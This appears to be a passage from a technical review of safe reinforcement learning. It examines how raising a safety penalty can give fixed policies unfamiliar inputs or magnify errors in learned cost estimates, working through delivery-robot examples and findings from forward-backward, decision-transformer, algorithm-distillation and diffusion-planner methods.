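Bendib and colleagues argue that the policy also learns very little from most of these examples. They describe each policy by its feature occupancy, the discounted total of the state features it collects, so its return on a task is the dot product of this total with z. They prove that, for uniformly drawn vectors of length 1, the average variance in return between policies equals the total variance of the feature occupancies divided by d. Suppose d is 50 and policies differ in only two directions, with a variance of 1 in each. Returns then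 have a standard deviation of 1 for a task vector along one of those directions. For uniformly drawn vectors, the average variance is 2/50, which is a standard deviation of 0.2. Good and bad policies therefore earn almost the same return on most training tasks, and noise can hide the difference. Bendib and colleagues call this signal dilution.

For a safety penalty, signal dilution means that the policy may handle −z_C badly even though the sampling doesn't exclude it. If policies differ widely in how much cost they incur, avoiding cost is an informative task, but training seldom includes anything close to it. If the data contain few ways of avoiding cost, even training on −z_C itself would give a weak signal. Ollivier adds that forward-backward policies are optimal for the reward encoded in z only if F is trained perfectly, and that otherwise they follow the errors in F. Actions missing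 from the training data can also cause such errors, and *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies them as a source of extrapolation errors.

The direction −z_C is unfamiliar if training used a restricted set of vectors that leaves it out, which can happen when the training tasks are all goals to reach. Ollivier defines a goal-reaching reward as positive in a single state and zero everywhere else. A policy trained only on such rewards has never had a task that makes a state worse than its surroundings, so avoidance may lie well outside its training range. Ollivier also describes random rewards that combine several states with positive and negative weights, and these include avoidance.

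The same gap can appear when vectors come from recorded behaviour. Bendib and colleagues replace uniform sampling with vectors computed from the features along stretches of the dataset, which raises zero-shot performance by 20% on average. Suppose the two features are progress and wetness, and neither is ever negative. All the training vectors then lie between 0° and 90°, but every λ greater than zero in the example above gives a negative angle, so the improved sampling would leave out every penalty. This need not happen, because learned features can have either sign. The average improvement doesn't show whether it does, since common test tasks, as Bendib and colleagues note, ask for plausible movements such as gaits, jumps and flips.

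### FB-safe, and what its results can tell an operator

The closest practical test is FB-safe, which Joonkyu Min, an undergraduate at Seoul National University, described in an unreviewed blog post on 1 June 2025. Min (2025), in *Can Zero-shot RL enable test time safety?*, trained a forward-backward model without rewards or costs and then gave it the vector z_R − λz_C. The weight comes from averages over the data:

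λ = E[R(s)]/E[C(s)].

With this weight, the penalised reward averages zero over the dataset. Suppose the robot's data contain each of its two routes once. The rewards add up to 8 and the costs to 2, so λ is 4, which is enough to make the dry route better. Now add 20 moves of aimless driving on dry tiles, each with a reward of −1. The rewards then add up to −12 and λ becomes −6, which rewards the robot for driving through water. The rule therefore makes sense only when the average reward is positive. It also produces the largest penalties when cost is rare in the data, which is when the estimate of z_C is based on the fewest examples.

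FB-safe applies the penalty only in states where its estimate of future cost exceeds a threshold ε. In those states the agent follows the policy for z_R − λz_C, which is meant to bring it back to safety, and in all others it follows the policy for z_R. Min writes the estimated cost as Q*_C, which by the post's formula for optimal values would be the cost of a policy that maximizes cost. If the code follows that notation, the agent switches when the estimated cost of that policy exceeds ε, even if its ordinary policy would have stayed safe.

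Min tested the method on simulated safety tasks, using cost thresholds of 10, 20 and 40, three random seeds and 20 episodes per run, and averaged the results. FB-safe had a much lower cost than the plain forward-backward policy. Min also describes it as competitive with four methods that had access to rewards and costs during training. When Min varied λ, small values did not prevent risky behaviour, and larger values lowered both cost and reward. Min reports no point at which a larger λ made the agent less safe.

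This is mild evidence that penalised task vectors can work over some range, but not much evidence of where that range ends. Min doesn't compare the penalised vectors with those used in training. Under the switching rule, the penalised policy controls only some of the steps, and averaging over tasks and thresholds could hide a failure on one task or at one threshold. An overcautious policy would also lower both cost and reward.

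A search found no other tests of zero-shot policies under growing penalties, and FB-safe does not isolate the effect of an unfamiliar vector. To isolate it, an experiment would keep F and B fixed, raise λ with and without rescaling, and compare the results with agents trained afresh at each λ. Related work tends to change something else at the same time. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) also separate rewards and costs from predictions of where the agent will go, and choose actions by subtracting λ times the estimated future cost from the estimated future reward. But their prediction network never takes λ as an input, and the agent keeps learning while λ changes. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) argues for searching among the learned policies after computing the task vector, but this search would also change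 what the policy receives.

### Policies that take the multiplier as input

A policy can also take λ directly as an input, alongside the state. The designer chooses the training penalties in advance, so the trained range is easier to describe than a region of task vectors.

Lee, Heo and colleagues, in *Dual Variable Actor-Critic for Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw a random λ for each training episode and train on the reward

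(r − λc)/(1 + λ).

The divisor gives reward and cost the same weights that Spoor and colleagues gave their gradients, so a large λ doesn't inflate the training reward. After training, the operator sets a budget, and a binary search finds the λ whose estimated cost matches that budget.

This works only if cost never rises as λ rises. Lee and colleagues prove that it doesn't, for policies that are optimal at every λ. Suppose λ′ is larger than λ, and the best policies for λ and λ′ have returns R and R′ and costs C and C′. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own setting, so

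R − λC ≥ R′ − λC′ and R′ − λ′C′ ≥ R − λ′C.

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ′ − λ)(C − C′) ≥ 0, so C′ cannot be larger than C. An operator can use this as a test. If the measured cost in the same environment clearly rises when λ goes up, the policy is not optimal for at least one of the two settings. The operator can't tell from this test whether the cause is an unfamiliar input or poor learning inside the trained range.

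Lee and colleagues found that varying λ produced policies as safe as those of the comparison methods on three of four simulated navigation tasks. On the fourth, where a robot has to press buttons while avoiding moving obstacles, the policies were less safe and less efficient, and the method did not learn the full range of behaviour. They attribute this to the difficulty of completing that task while keeping safety violations low. Sharing one network across values of λ doesn't always make the policy worse. On a task with goals and hazards, their policy reached a penalised return of 4.6 at λ = 0.6, compared with 2.6 for an agent trained at that value alone for the same number of steps.

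The robot was also tested with twelve hazards after training with eight. Choosing λ from states in the stored training data gave a cost of 36.6 and a reward of 13.4. Choosing it from the states the robot was currently in lowered the cost to 33.2 and the reward to 11.1. The λ that suits an old environment may therefore be too low for a new one, which is a good reason to let λ change while the robot is working.

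Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do this by updating λ after each round of operation, with the same simple rule that ordinary methods use only in training. This solves the problem of the robot with a budget of 0.5, for which no single λ produced the best mixture of routes. With a step size of 0.1, λ rises by 0.15 after a trip through the puddle and falls by 0.05 after a trip round it. Starting from λ = 1.95, the robot drives through the puddle once, which raises λ to 2.10. If it chooses the dry route when the two routes tie at λ = 2, it then takes the dry route three times, which brings λ back to 1.95. The cycle then repeats, so one trip in four goes through the puddle, exactly as the budget allows.

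Because the network already contains a policy for each λ, it can respond immediately when λ changes. In a small example by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the conditioned policy changed its behaviour in the same round that λ crossed the switching point. An ordinary method that was still learning took about 8,000 rounds to change, and λ kept growing in the meantime. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also trained an agent to divide its time between four regions, with minimum shares of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. All 100 runs, each 200,000 steps long, met all four minimums.

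### When the multiplier keeps rising

The automatic update raises λ as long as cost is above the budget, even if the policy never trained on values that high. Suppose training covered λ from 0 to 5, the step size is 0.1 and the cost is 5 over budget in every round. Starting from zero, λ rises by 0.5 a round. It reaches 5 in round 10 and leaves the trained range in round 11, at 5.5.

The result depends on how the network extrapolates. If it behaves the same for every λ above 5 as it does at 5, the cost stays where it was and λ continues to rise, reaching 50 after 100 rounds. The behaviour gets no worse, but the multiplier no longer controls it. If the network extrapolates in the wrong direction, a higher λ leads to a higher cost, which makes λ rise faster. This is a feedback loop, because the policy's failure to reduce the cost raises λ, which moves the policy's input further from the training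 data.

A policy that meets its budget at λ = 3 will not normally start this loop and drive λ to 50. But λ can leave the training range if the budget is impossible to meet, if the new environment needs a stronger penalty than any used in training, or if a large step size raises λ too far over a few unlucky rounds. Once λ is high, it comes down slowly. If λ is 50 and the cost falls to 1 below budget, λ drops by 0.1 a round and takes 450 rounds to return to 5.

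Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the average cost stays within budget and the multiplier λ stays bounded with high probability. This is because a large enough λ makes exceeding the budget a bad choice. Suppose one policy has a return of R_0 and stays at least m below budget, and no policy has a return above R_max. A policy's score is its return plus λ times the budget minus its cost, (budget − cost). The safe policy therefore scores at least R_0 + λm, while any policy at or over budget scores at most R_max. Once λ exceeds (R_max − R_0)/m, the best policy must be below budget, so λ has to fall. For the robot, R_max is 6, R_0 is 2 and m is 0.5, so λ has to fall once it exceeds 8, if not sooner. One round can raise λ by at most 0.15, so if λ starts at zero and the policy is exact, λ can never exceed 8.15.

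Two assumptions in this argument rule out the feedback. First, some policy must stay strictly below the budget, which excludes impossible budgets. Second, the agent must follow the best policy for whatever value λ takes, which excludes a policy that doesn't respond to λ. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues don't list the second among their numbered assumptions because it is part of how they define the policy. They say that training satisfies it if the network is expressive enough. But a network that can represent the right response at λ = 50 may still not have learned it if training never included values near 50.

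Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, explicitly assume in their bound on constraint violations that the learned policy is close to optimal for all λ ≥ 0. In their experiments, however, they drew λ only from 0 to 15 during training. They also assume that cost changes smoothly with λ, which they expect of neural networks. Smoothness does not prevent this feedback, because even a policy that ignores λ satisfies the assumption: its cost does not change with λ at all.

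Their experiments come close to showing a runaway multiplier. Each agent controlled the electricity use of a building with solar panels and a battery, and together the buildings had to keep average grid use below 27% of peak demand. They could postpone demand but were supposed to meet it eventually. When each building adjusted its own multiplier λ and averaged it with its neighbours' values, the multipliers settled on a common value and the buildings met both requirements. When the buildings did not share their multipliers, λ rose to a hard cap of 15 in two buildings that had twice the demand of the others. Grid use stayed below the limit, but only because the buildings kept postponing demand.

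The policies were the same in both versions, so the lack of coordination drove λ to the cap. Because the cap was also the top of the trained range, the policies never received an unfamiliar λ. An operator who finds λ stuck at its cap should check whether the budget is achievable and whether the agents are coordinating before concluding that the policy has stopped responding.

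## Raising the penalty when the policy reads past rewards or return targets

A penalty can change a fixed policy's input even if the policy takes neither λ nor a task vector as input. Some policies are sequence models, which predict the next action from a list of earlier states, actions and rewards. If an operator subtracts the penalty from those rewards, the policy's input changes with λ. Other sequence models take a target for the remaining return as input, and a penalty can change that target too.

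### Learning from a recorded history

Algorithm distillation trains a network to imitate a learning process. As Moeini and colleagues describe it, the designer runs existing reinforcement learning algorithms on many tasks and keeps every episode in order, from the clumsy early ones to the competent late ones. The network then learns to predict each recorded action a from the current state s and the history H of everything before it, by minimising

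−log π(a | s, H).

Returns rise over each history, so the network can predict the later actions well only if it has learned how the algorithm improved. On a new task, the history consists of the policy's own episodes, and the policy's behaviour can improve while its parameters stay fixed. One hypothesis is that the network has learned to run its own reinforcement learning algorithm each time it computes an action.

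The safe version of the method is trained on the histories of a safe reinforcement learning algorithm, which contain costs as well as rewards. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, report that it performed poorly in earlier tests on unseen tasks. The return of two simulated running robots stayed below zero in every episode, and a simulated car rarely reached its goal. They replaced the training histories with those of a purpose-built teacher, which searches for the hidden task while the budget allows and then follows the best behaviour it knows. The earlier failures happened without anyone raising a penalty, so an operator who raises λ on a new task and gets bad behaviour should first check how the policy behaves there at the old λ.

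### One collision at different penalties

Suppose the history contains penalised rewards, r − λc, and the robot bumps into something on a step with reward 0 and cost 1. Kwon and colleagues pass the rewards and costs in their histories through the signed logarithm,

sign(x) · log(1 + |x|),

which keeps the sign and order of the values but brings large ones closer together. The table shows what the policy would receive with and without it.

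| λ | Recorded value | After the signed logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.69 |
| 5 | −5 | −1.79 |
| 100 | −100 | −4.62 |
| 1,000 | −1,000 | −6.91 |

If training used penalties up to 5, a collision at λ = 100 gives the policy an input 20 times as large as the largest collision penalty in the training data. The logarithm reduces this ratio to about 2.6, but the input is still outside the trained range.

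The logarithm also obscures differences in reward when the penalty is large. A harmless step is recorded as 1.79 if its reward is 5 and as 0 if its reward is 0, so the policy can easily tell the two apart. At λ = 100, a collision is recorded as −4.56 if the step's reward is 5 and as −4.62 if it is 0.

The history is the same at every λ until the first collision, so a test run without a collision doesn't show how the policy handles a large penalty. The unfamiliar number enters the input right after the collision, when the operator most needs careful behaviour, and stays there until the history grows too long and the oldest entries drop out. The policy may respond sensibly and avoid that place, as it would after a −5, but its training doesn't guarantee this. Neither Moeini and colleagues nor Kwon and colleagues tested this case, because both record reward and cost separately.

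Recording rewards and costs separately keeps λ out of the history. In Kwon and colleagues' network, each step adds a state, an action, a reward and a cost to the history, and each type of entry has its own encoder. The collision is recorded as reward 0 and cost 1 whatever λ is. This removes the unfamiliar input, but raising λ then no longer affects the policy. The operator has to change the policy's behaviour in some other way, for instance through a remaining budget or by adjusting the action probabilities after the network has computed them, as Kwon and colleagues do with a method called A-Lag.

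Any such change still affects the history indirectly. Suppose every training history comes from a robot that cuts corners closely, and an adjustment outside the network now makes it keep a metre away from every wall. After a few episodes, the history contains positions and actions that appear in no training history, although its rewards and costs are all ordinary. Kwon and colleagues point out that the actual cost need not fall as λ rises, because different actions lead to a different history.

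### Steering by a return target and a budget

The constrained decision transformer works from targets. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start with a fixed set of recorded episodes and label every step with two sums, the reward and the cost still to come in that episode. The network learns to predict the recorded action from these labels and the last ten steps. After training, the operator supplies the initial labels. A return target of 80 and a remaining budget of 10, for example, tell the policy to collect 80 more reward at a cost of at most 10. After each step, the program subtracts what the agent received:

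R_{t+1} = R_t − r_t and C_{t+1} = C_t − c_t.

*CORMA* (2026) still gives the same inputs and the same update as the traditional form of the method.

For the delivery robot, a trip around the puddle starts with the labels (2, 0), and a trip straight through it starts with (6, 2). After one dry move with a reward of −1, the labels for the trip around the puddle become (3, 0), because the robot still has to make up for the −1.

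A label records the cost that the episode went on to incur, so the network learns to match the budget rather than stay below it. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the main weakness of the approach, because training treats both return and cost as numbers to match, when the return should be maximised and the cost kept within a limit. The robot has learned that trips labelled 2 go through the water, so it tends to take that route when the operator gives it a budget of 2.

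The update can also produce a budget that never occurs in training. Costs are never negative, so the cost still to come can't be either. But if the robot starts with a budget of 1 and crosses two wet tiles, its remaining budget becomes −1. Kwon and colleagues avoid this in their training histories by stopping the budget at zero. They also record the remaining budget instead of the cost still to come, so an episode can end with some budget unused.

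### When the penalty enters the target

The original decision transformer has a return target but no budget. A designer who wants to make it safer might train it on penalised returns and later raise the penalty when calculating the target. Suppose training used λ = 1 and produced penalised returns between 0 and 100. An episode with reward 60 and cost 4 has a penalised return of 56 at λ = 1, which is inside that range. The same episode's return falls below the range once λ exceeds 15, and at λ = 50 it is −140.

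A target inside the range can also mislead the policy. At λ = 50, a target of 60 could mean a reward of 60 and no cost. But the network learned what 60 means at λ = 1, where that target also described episodes with a reward of 64 and a cost of 4. The target therefore doesn't indicate to the policy that the operator wants fewer accidents.

Updating the target causes a further problem. Suppose the target is 80, λ is 50, and the robot collides on a step with reward 0. The penalised reward for that step is −50, and subtracting it raises the target to 130, more than any training episode achieved. At λ = 1 the target would have risen only to 81. A larger penalty therefore raises the target more after a collision. Liu and colleagues found that higher return targets could lead to higher costs in their own model, so a policy like this might take more risks after a collision. This is an inference from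 the arithmetic and their result, since they never put a penalty into the target.

With separate targets, the same episode is labeled (60, 4) at every λ. An operator who wants more caution lowers the budget instead of raising a penalty, and must also choose a return target for the lower budget.

### Targets that conflict

Suppose the operator of the delivery robot asks for a return of 6 with a budget of 0. In the training data, every trip straight through the puddle has a return of 6, and every trip round it has a cost of 0. No trip has both, so the pair is out of distribution.

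Bai and colleagues give a formula for what an ideal network would learn from unlimited data. If F is the pair of targets and π_β is the behaviour in the recorded data, the probability of an action is

π(a | s, F) = π_β(a | s) · P(F | s, a) / P(F | s).

This is the share of episodes with that action among recorded episodes that went on to achieve F. Suppose 60 of 100 recorded trips went straight and 40 went round. For F = (2, 0), going round has probability 0.4 × 1/0.4 = 1. For F = (6, 0), the formula gives 0/0 for both routes, so the data don't determine what the robot should do. The network still produces an action, which may match the return target and take the robot through the puddle, or match the budget and take it round.

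Liu and colleagues describe this problem in similar terms. They call a pair of return target and cost limit infeasible if the target is above the highest return that any episode in the dataset achieved at exactly that total cost. They say it is hard to tell whether a policy given such a pair will reach the target and break the limit, or keep to the limit and earn less.

To fix this, they add such pairs to the training data. They draw a budget at random, then a return target too high for it, and find the highest-return recorded episode that stays within the budget. They copy its states and actions but shift its labels so that it starts with the infeasible pair. For the pair (6, 0), the best episode within budget is the trip round the puddle. Its copy starts with the labels (6, 0) instead of (2, 0), and every later return label is also 4 higher. From this copy, the network learns to go round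 the puddle when the two targets conflict.

Liu and colleagues tested the model on five simulated tasks in which a car, a drone or a four-legged robot had to run fast or move in circles while staying inside a safe region. The running tasks also had a speed limit. Each result is an average over 20 episodes for each of three random seeds. The table gives averages over the five tasks, with cost as a multiple of the budget, so values above 1 are unsafe.

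| Version | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 83.0 | 0.72 |
| Without relabelled episodes | 85.0 | 1.54 |
| Without randomness in its actions | 86.0 | 4.55 |
| Plain decision transformer with a budget input | 86.4 | 4.42 |

Without the relabelled episodes, the model exceeded the budget on all five tasks and gained about two points of return. The version that always takes its best guess instead of sampling an action also did badly, though most of its excess came from one task, where it reached 17.5 times the budget. A decision transformer with only a budget input added exceeded the budget on every task.

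In a more direct test, Liu and colleagues held the budget fixed and raised the return target. The actual return rose and then levelled off. When the policy was trained without relabelled episodes, its cost kept rising and eventually exceeded the limit, but the full model stayed within the limit even at large targets. This is some of the clearest evidence that an unfamiliar instruction can make a fixed policy unsafe, because adding training examples for the unfamiliar pairs removed the problem. However, the experiment didn't test a growing penalty, and part of the increase in cost may have come from the policy aiming for more return, as instructed.

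Unfamiliar targets don't always cause harm. Liu and colleagues also raised the budget above the highest cost in the dataset. The constrained decision transformer's behaviour levelled off, and its cost stayed below the budget. A simpler network, which received the budget alongside the current state and learned by imitation, did much worse, with its cost rising sharply on one task and its return dropping on the others. The effect of extrapolation therefore depended on the model. However, this test loosened the budget, whereas someone who raises a safety penalty wants the policy to be more cautious.

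### What later work found about target pairs

Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, agree that an overly optimistic return target can push the policy out of distribution. They add that even a sensible cost budget may be rare as a label. If the budget is 10, few recorded episodes may have a total cost close to 10, so the network has few examples of how to act on that label. Episodes with a cost of 3 would also be within budget, but their labels start at 3.

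Their method discards every episode that exceeds the budget and shifts the cost labels of the rest so that they all start at the budget. With a budget of 10, the labels for an episode with a cost of 3 go from 10 to 7 instead of from 3 to 0. The network can learn from every safe episode and always starts from the same budget. In their experiments, the method satisfied the constraint on 35 of 38 tasks. But the designer has to choose the budget before training, so an operator who later sets a stricter one would again give the policy an unfamiliar input.

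Bai and colleagues describe mathematically how rare pairs affect the result. Let α be the smallest probability, over all starting states, that the recorded behaviour achieves the target pair. Let ε be the largest probability that a step departs from fixed, predictable rules, and H the number of steps in an episode. They prove that the expected return falls short of its target by at most

K · ε · (1/α + 2) · H²,

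where K is a constant. If the recorded behaviour achieves the pair in one episode out of ten, the bracket is 12. If it does so in one out of a thousand, the bracket is 1,002, and the limit on the error is about 84 times as large. They conclude that asking for a high return with a low budget is unreliable when the dataset contains few episodes that are both safe and successful.

The bound describes the worst case, so the real error may be much smaller. It also assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any policy, so it leaves out the errors an actual network makes when it extrapolates. The inequality for cost has the same form as the one for return, so it limits how far the cost can fall below its target, whereas a safety guarantee would have to limit how far the cost can rise above it. If no recorded episode achieves the pair of targets, α is zero and the theorem doesn't apply.

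Some pairs that no recorded episode achieves are still possible in the environment. Suppose one recorded trip avoids the puddle but then takes a long detour, and another goes through the puddle but then takes a short cut. A robot could combine the safe first half of one trip with the quick second half of the other. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Safe Decision Transformer with Learning-based Constraints*, say that the constrained decision transformer often lacks this ability, which researchers call stitching. The policy may therefore miss an ambitious target even when the target is achievable.

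The operator also has little guidance on what to ask for. *Adaptable Safe Policy Learning from Multi-task Data with Constraint Prioritized Decision Transformer* criticises earlier methods for relying on return targets that people choose by rules of thumb. Someone who tightens the budget but keeps the old return target may create a conflict without noticing. For the robot, the safer route corresponds to (2, 0), but an operator who wants more safety might simply change (6, 2) to (6, 0).

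### A large penalty that training already includes

A large penalty need not cause any of these problems if the network's training data already contained it. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a large penalty in this way. Its planner is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise in many small steps until it has a plausible sequence of states and actions. The agent executes the first few actions of this plan and then makes a new one.

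The diffusion network receives the cost limit as an input, so it tends to generate plans within that limit. A separate network predicts each plan's return, and at every denoising step the planner adjusts the plan slightly to increase that prediction. These adjustments can push the plan over the cost limit, because in many datasets the episodes with the highest returns also have high costs.

The penalty corrects the return predictor. Before training it, Chen and colleagues check each recorded trajectory for costs in its first f steps, which the agent would execute before planning again. If they find any costs, they call the trajectory infeasible and add a negative number, r_us, to the return that the predictor learns. They leave the returns of all other trajectories, the diffusion model and its cost limit unchanged.

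To choose r_us, they require the best possible infeasible trajectory to score below the worst possible feasible one. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, a plan has L steps and the discount factor is γ, the highest possible return is r_max(1 − γ^L)/(1 − γ) and the lowest is r_min(1 − γ^L)/(1 − γ). The penalty must therefore satisfy

r_us < (r_min − r_max)(1 − γ^L)/(1 − γ).

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, a plan has 32 steps and γ is 0.99. Then 0.99^32 is about 0.725, and the penalty must be below −27.5. With r_us = −28, an infeasible trajectory scores at most −0.5 and a feasible one at least 0. This formula multiplies the gap between the best and worst rewards by a length of time, as the Minmax penalty formula does in fresh training, and it is just as conservative. Real trajectories seldom earn the highest or lowest reward on every step, so a smaller penalty will often separate feasible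 trajectories from infeasible ones. Chen and colleagues call the bound a conservative guideline.

The predictor learned from labels that included the penalty of −28, and no network takes the penalty as an input when the agent runs. The same penalty would be a problem if it suddenly appeared in the history or return target of a policy trained with λ = 1. An operator who wants more caution changes the cost limit, which the diffusion network received during training. Changing r_us after training would have no effect without retraining the predictor.

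A penalty can still be too large. A penalty of −10,000 would also separate the trajectories, but the predictor could then blur the differences between safe plans, which are at most 27.5, and the planner needs those differences to choose a good safe plan. A very large λ can similarly blur a value network's estimates in fresh training.

The experiments support relabelling, though they don't test the size of the penalty. Without relabelling, guiding the planner more strongly towards high return increased the reward but pushed costs over the limit. With relabelling, the planner stayed within the limit, and it became more cautious as Chen and colleagues increased f, the number of early steps they check for costs. On a benchmark of 38 tasks with a cost limit of 10, the full method stayed within the limit on 36, compared with 16 for the constrained decision transformer. Without retraining, it also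 kept to a limit that changed from 1 to 3 to 10 within an episode.

Relabelling has to work together with the cost limit. In simulated driving, Chen and colleagues varied how strongly the cost limit and the predicted return influenced the plan. When the limit's influence was at its weakest setting and the return's at its strongest, the cost was 1.84 times the limit. Doubling the limit's influence reduced the cost to 0.87 times the limit and lowered the return only slightly.

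## How a large penalty magnifies errors in learned cost estimates

A large λ can be unsafe even when the policy doesn't take λ as an input. Many agents learn to estimate each action's future reward, Q_r, and future cost, Q_c, then take the action with the highest Q_r − λQ_c. Neither network receives λ, so raising it doesn't immediately make their inputs unfamiliar. But a higher λ can change which action the agent takes, and therefore which states it reaches next. If the estimates were learned from a fixed dataset, the chosen action may be one that rarely appears in the dataset and has a cost estimate that is far too low.

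### Why estimates fail for missing actions

A cost network learns from recorded moves. When action a leads from s to s′ with cost c, training shifts Q_c(s, a) towards c + γQ_c(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the current policy would take in s′. If the data doesn't include a′ in s′, Q_c(s′, a′) is an extrapolation, and training carries its error into the estimate for the recorded action a. With a fixed dataset, no new experience corrects that error. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trace errors in estimated safety costs to this mismatch between the policy's actions and the recorded ones.

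Random errors in cost estimates don't cancel out when a policy chooses the action with the lowest estimate, because that choice favours underestimates. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that minimising a noisy cost estimate produces an underestimate even if the noise averages zero. Suppose ten actions all have a true cost of 1, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest of the ten estimates averages 0.23. Training uses this low estimate as a target for earlier actions, so the bias accumulates. If every update added an underestimate of 0.1, the total could reach 10 with a discount factor γ of 0.99.

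The penalty weight λ determines how much the cost errors influence the choice. Suppose the ten actions also have equal true rewards, and the reward estimates have errors of the same size as the cost estimates. At λ = 0, the cost errors don't affect the choice, and the chosen action's cost estimate is correct on average. At λ = 1, the estimate is too low by 0.54 on average, and at λ = 3 by 0.73. This average error never exceeds 0.77, however large λ is, so most of the effect appears at modest penalties.

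Wu and colleagues measured the bias in SAC-Lag, a common algorithm that adjusts a Lagrange multiplier and reuses old experience while still collecting new experience. They compared its cost estimates with the average cost over 100 test episodes. The estimates were far too low, and the agent did poorly at staying within its cost limit. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes this bias as a general weakness of methods of this type.

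*Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026) reports an extreme case with the same algorithm. Each step in its tasks has a cost of 0 or 1, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the future cost must lie between 0 and 100. One cost network's estimates fell to about −800, and the agent's return collapsed. The policy was minimising λQ_c, and nothing kept the estimates above zero. Simsir and colleagues therefore set a floor of zero, but this does not correct underestimates that remain above zero, such as an estimate of 0.3 for an action whose true cost is 1.

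### How λ multiplies the error

Write the estimates as Q̂_r = Q_r + e_r and Q̂_c = Q_c + e_c, where e_r and e_c are the errors. The score that the agent maximises is then

Q̂_r − λQ̂_c = (Q_r − λQ_c) + (e_r − λe_c).

The last bracket is the error in the score. Its size reaches its maximum, |e_r| + λ|e_c|, when the two errors have opposite signs, for example when the reward estimate is too high and the cost estimate too low. Maximising the score favours this combination. If the cost estimate is 0.7 too low and the reward estimate is correct, the score is 0.7 too high at λ = 1 and 70 too high at λ = 100.

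Suppose the delivery robot can take one of two actions. Action A leads along its usual corridor, which appears in thousands of recorded trips. Action A has a reward value of 5 and a cost of 0.5, and both estimates are accurate. Action B leads through a loading bay that few trips entered. Action B has a reward value of 4 and a true cost of 1.0, but the network estimates its cost at 0.3.

| λ | Score of A | Estimated score of B | True score of B | Robot's choice | True cost of that choice |
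|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 4 | A | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.4 | 2 | A | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −1 | Either | 0.5 or 1.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | −6 | B | 1.0 |
| 100 | −45 | −26 | −96 | B | 1.0 |

A is better than B at every λ because it has a higher reward and a lower true cost. But B's estimated cost is 0.2 lower than A's and its reward is 1 lower, so the robot switches to B when λ passes 1/0.2 = 5. This switch doubles the true cost. Dividing the scores by 1 + λ, as Lee and colleagues do with their training rewards, would keep the numbers small, but the robot would still switch at 5.

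An operator who looks only at the estimates would see nothing wrong. The earlier proof that cost cannot rise with λ applies to the quantities the agent optimises, which here are the estimates, and the estimated cost does fall, from 0.5 to 0.3. Only measuring cost in the environment would show that the actual cost rises to 1.0.

Automatic adjustment of λ doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the budget is 0.4 and the estimates are unchanged. If the algorithm compares the budget with measured costs, B's cost of 1.0 raises λ further, which strengthens the robot's preference for B. If it uses estimated costs instead, λ hovers around 5 and the robot alternates between A and B. An equal mixture has an estimated cost of 0.4, which matches the budget, but its true cost is 0.75. Wu and colleagues point out that very inaccurate reward estimates can still be useful if they rank the actions correctly,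 whereas the algorithm has to compare the cost estimate with an absolute limit.

Still, a large λ also multiplies the true difference in cost, so not every error leads to a bad choice. If the network estimated B's cost at 0.6, which is still 0.4 too low, the robot would choose A at every λ. But if the errors reverse the order of the two costs, A's higher reward can outweigh the mistake only when λ is low.

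### Further errors in unfamiliar states

Once the robot enters the loading bay, it has few recorded trips to guide its next move. In the corridor, perhaps one of its four possible moves had a poor cost estimate, but in the bay all four do, including the cautious ones. The robot again picks a move whose cost happens to be underestimated. These later errors also help explain why B's estimated cost was low, because that estimate includes the estimated cost of every move after B, and each of these is the lowest of several unreliable numbers.

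Distribution shift occurs when a policy meets states and actions in different proportions from those in its training data. The shift can build up quickly even if each move is unlikely to take the policy out of familiar states. Suppose 5% of a robot's moves in familiar states take it to unfamiliar ones, and it never returns. After 20 moves, 64% of its trips will have left the familiar states. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) attributes the often unsafe behavior of agents trained on fixed data to the gap between that data and the real environment.

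In a forward-backward model, a higher λ changes both how the actions rank and the task vector that the network receives, so a single bad run can't show which change caused the failure.

### Making unfamiliar actions look more costly

One remedy is to make estimates deliberately pessimistic where data are scarce, by lowering reward estimates and raising cost estimates. *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same correction for both but reverses its sign for cost. Without that reversal, the correction would make unfamiliar actions look safer.

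Wu and colleagues train several cost networks that differ only in their initial weights. They estimate cost as the networks' average plus k times their standard deviation, which tends to be large where data are scarce. Suppose four networks estimate B's cost at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. The average is still 0.3, but the standard deviation is 0.31. For A they give 0.45, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.04. With k = 2, the adjusted costs are 0.57 for A and 0.92 for B, so the robot chooses A at every λ. With k = 0.5, they are 0.52 and 0.45, and this smaller margin delays the robot's mistaken switch to B until λ reaches about 16 but doesn't prevent it.

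A larger k also excludes good policies whose costs are uncertain. Wu and colleagues address this with a second change to the objective that stabilises learning near the cost limit, so that the networks' estimates gradually converge and the margin shrinks. The right k seems to depend on the task. When Simsir and colleagues ran this method for comparison, starting from its published settings, k was zero on nine of their ten tasks. Those agents kept collecting experience, which can correct a low cost estimate without any added margin.

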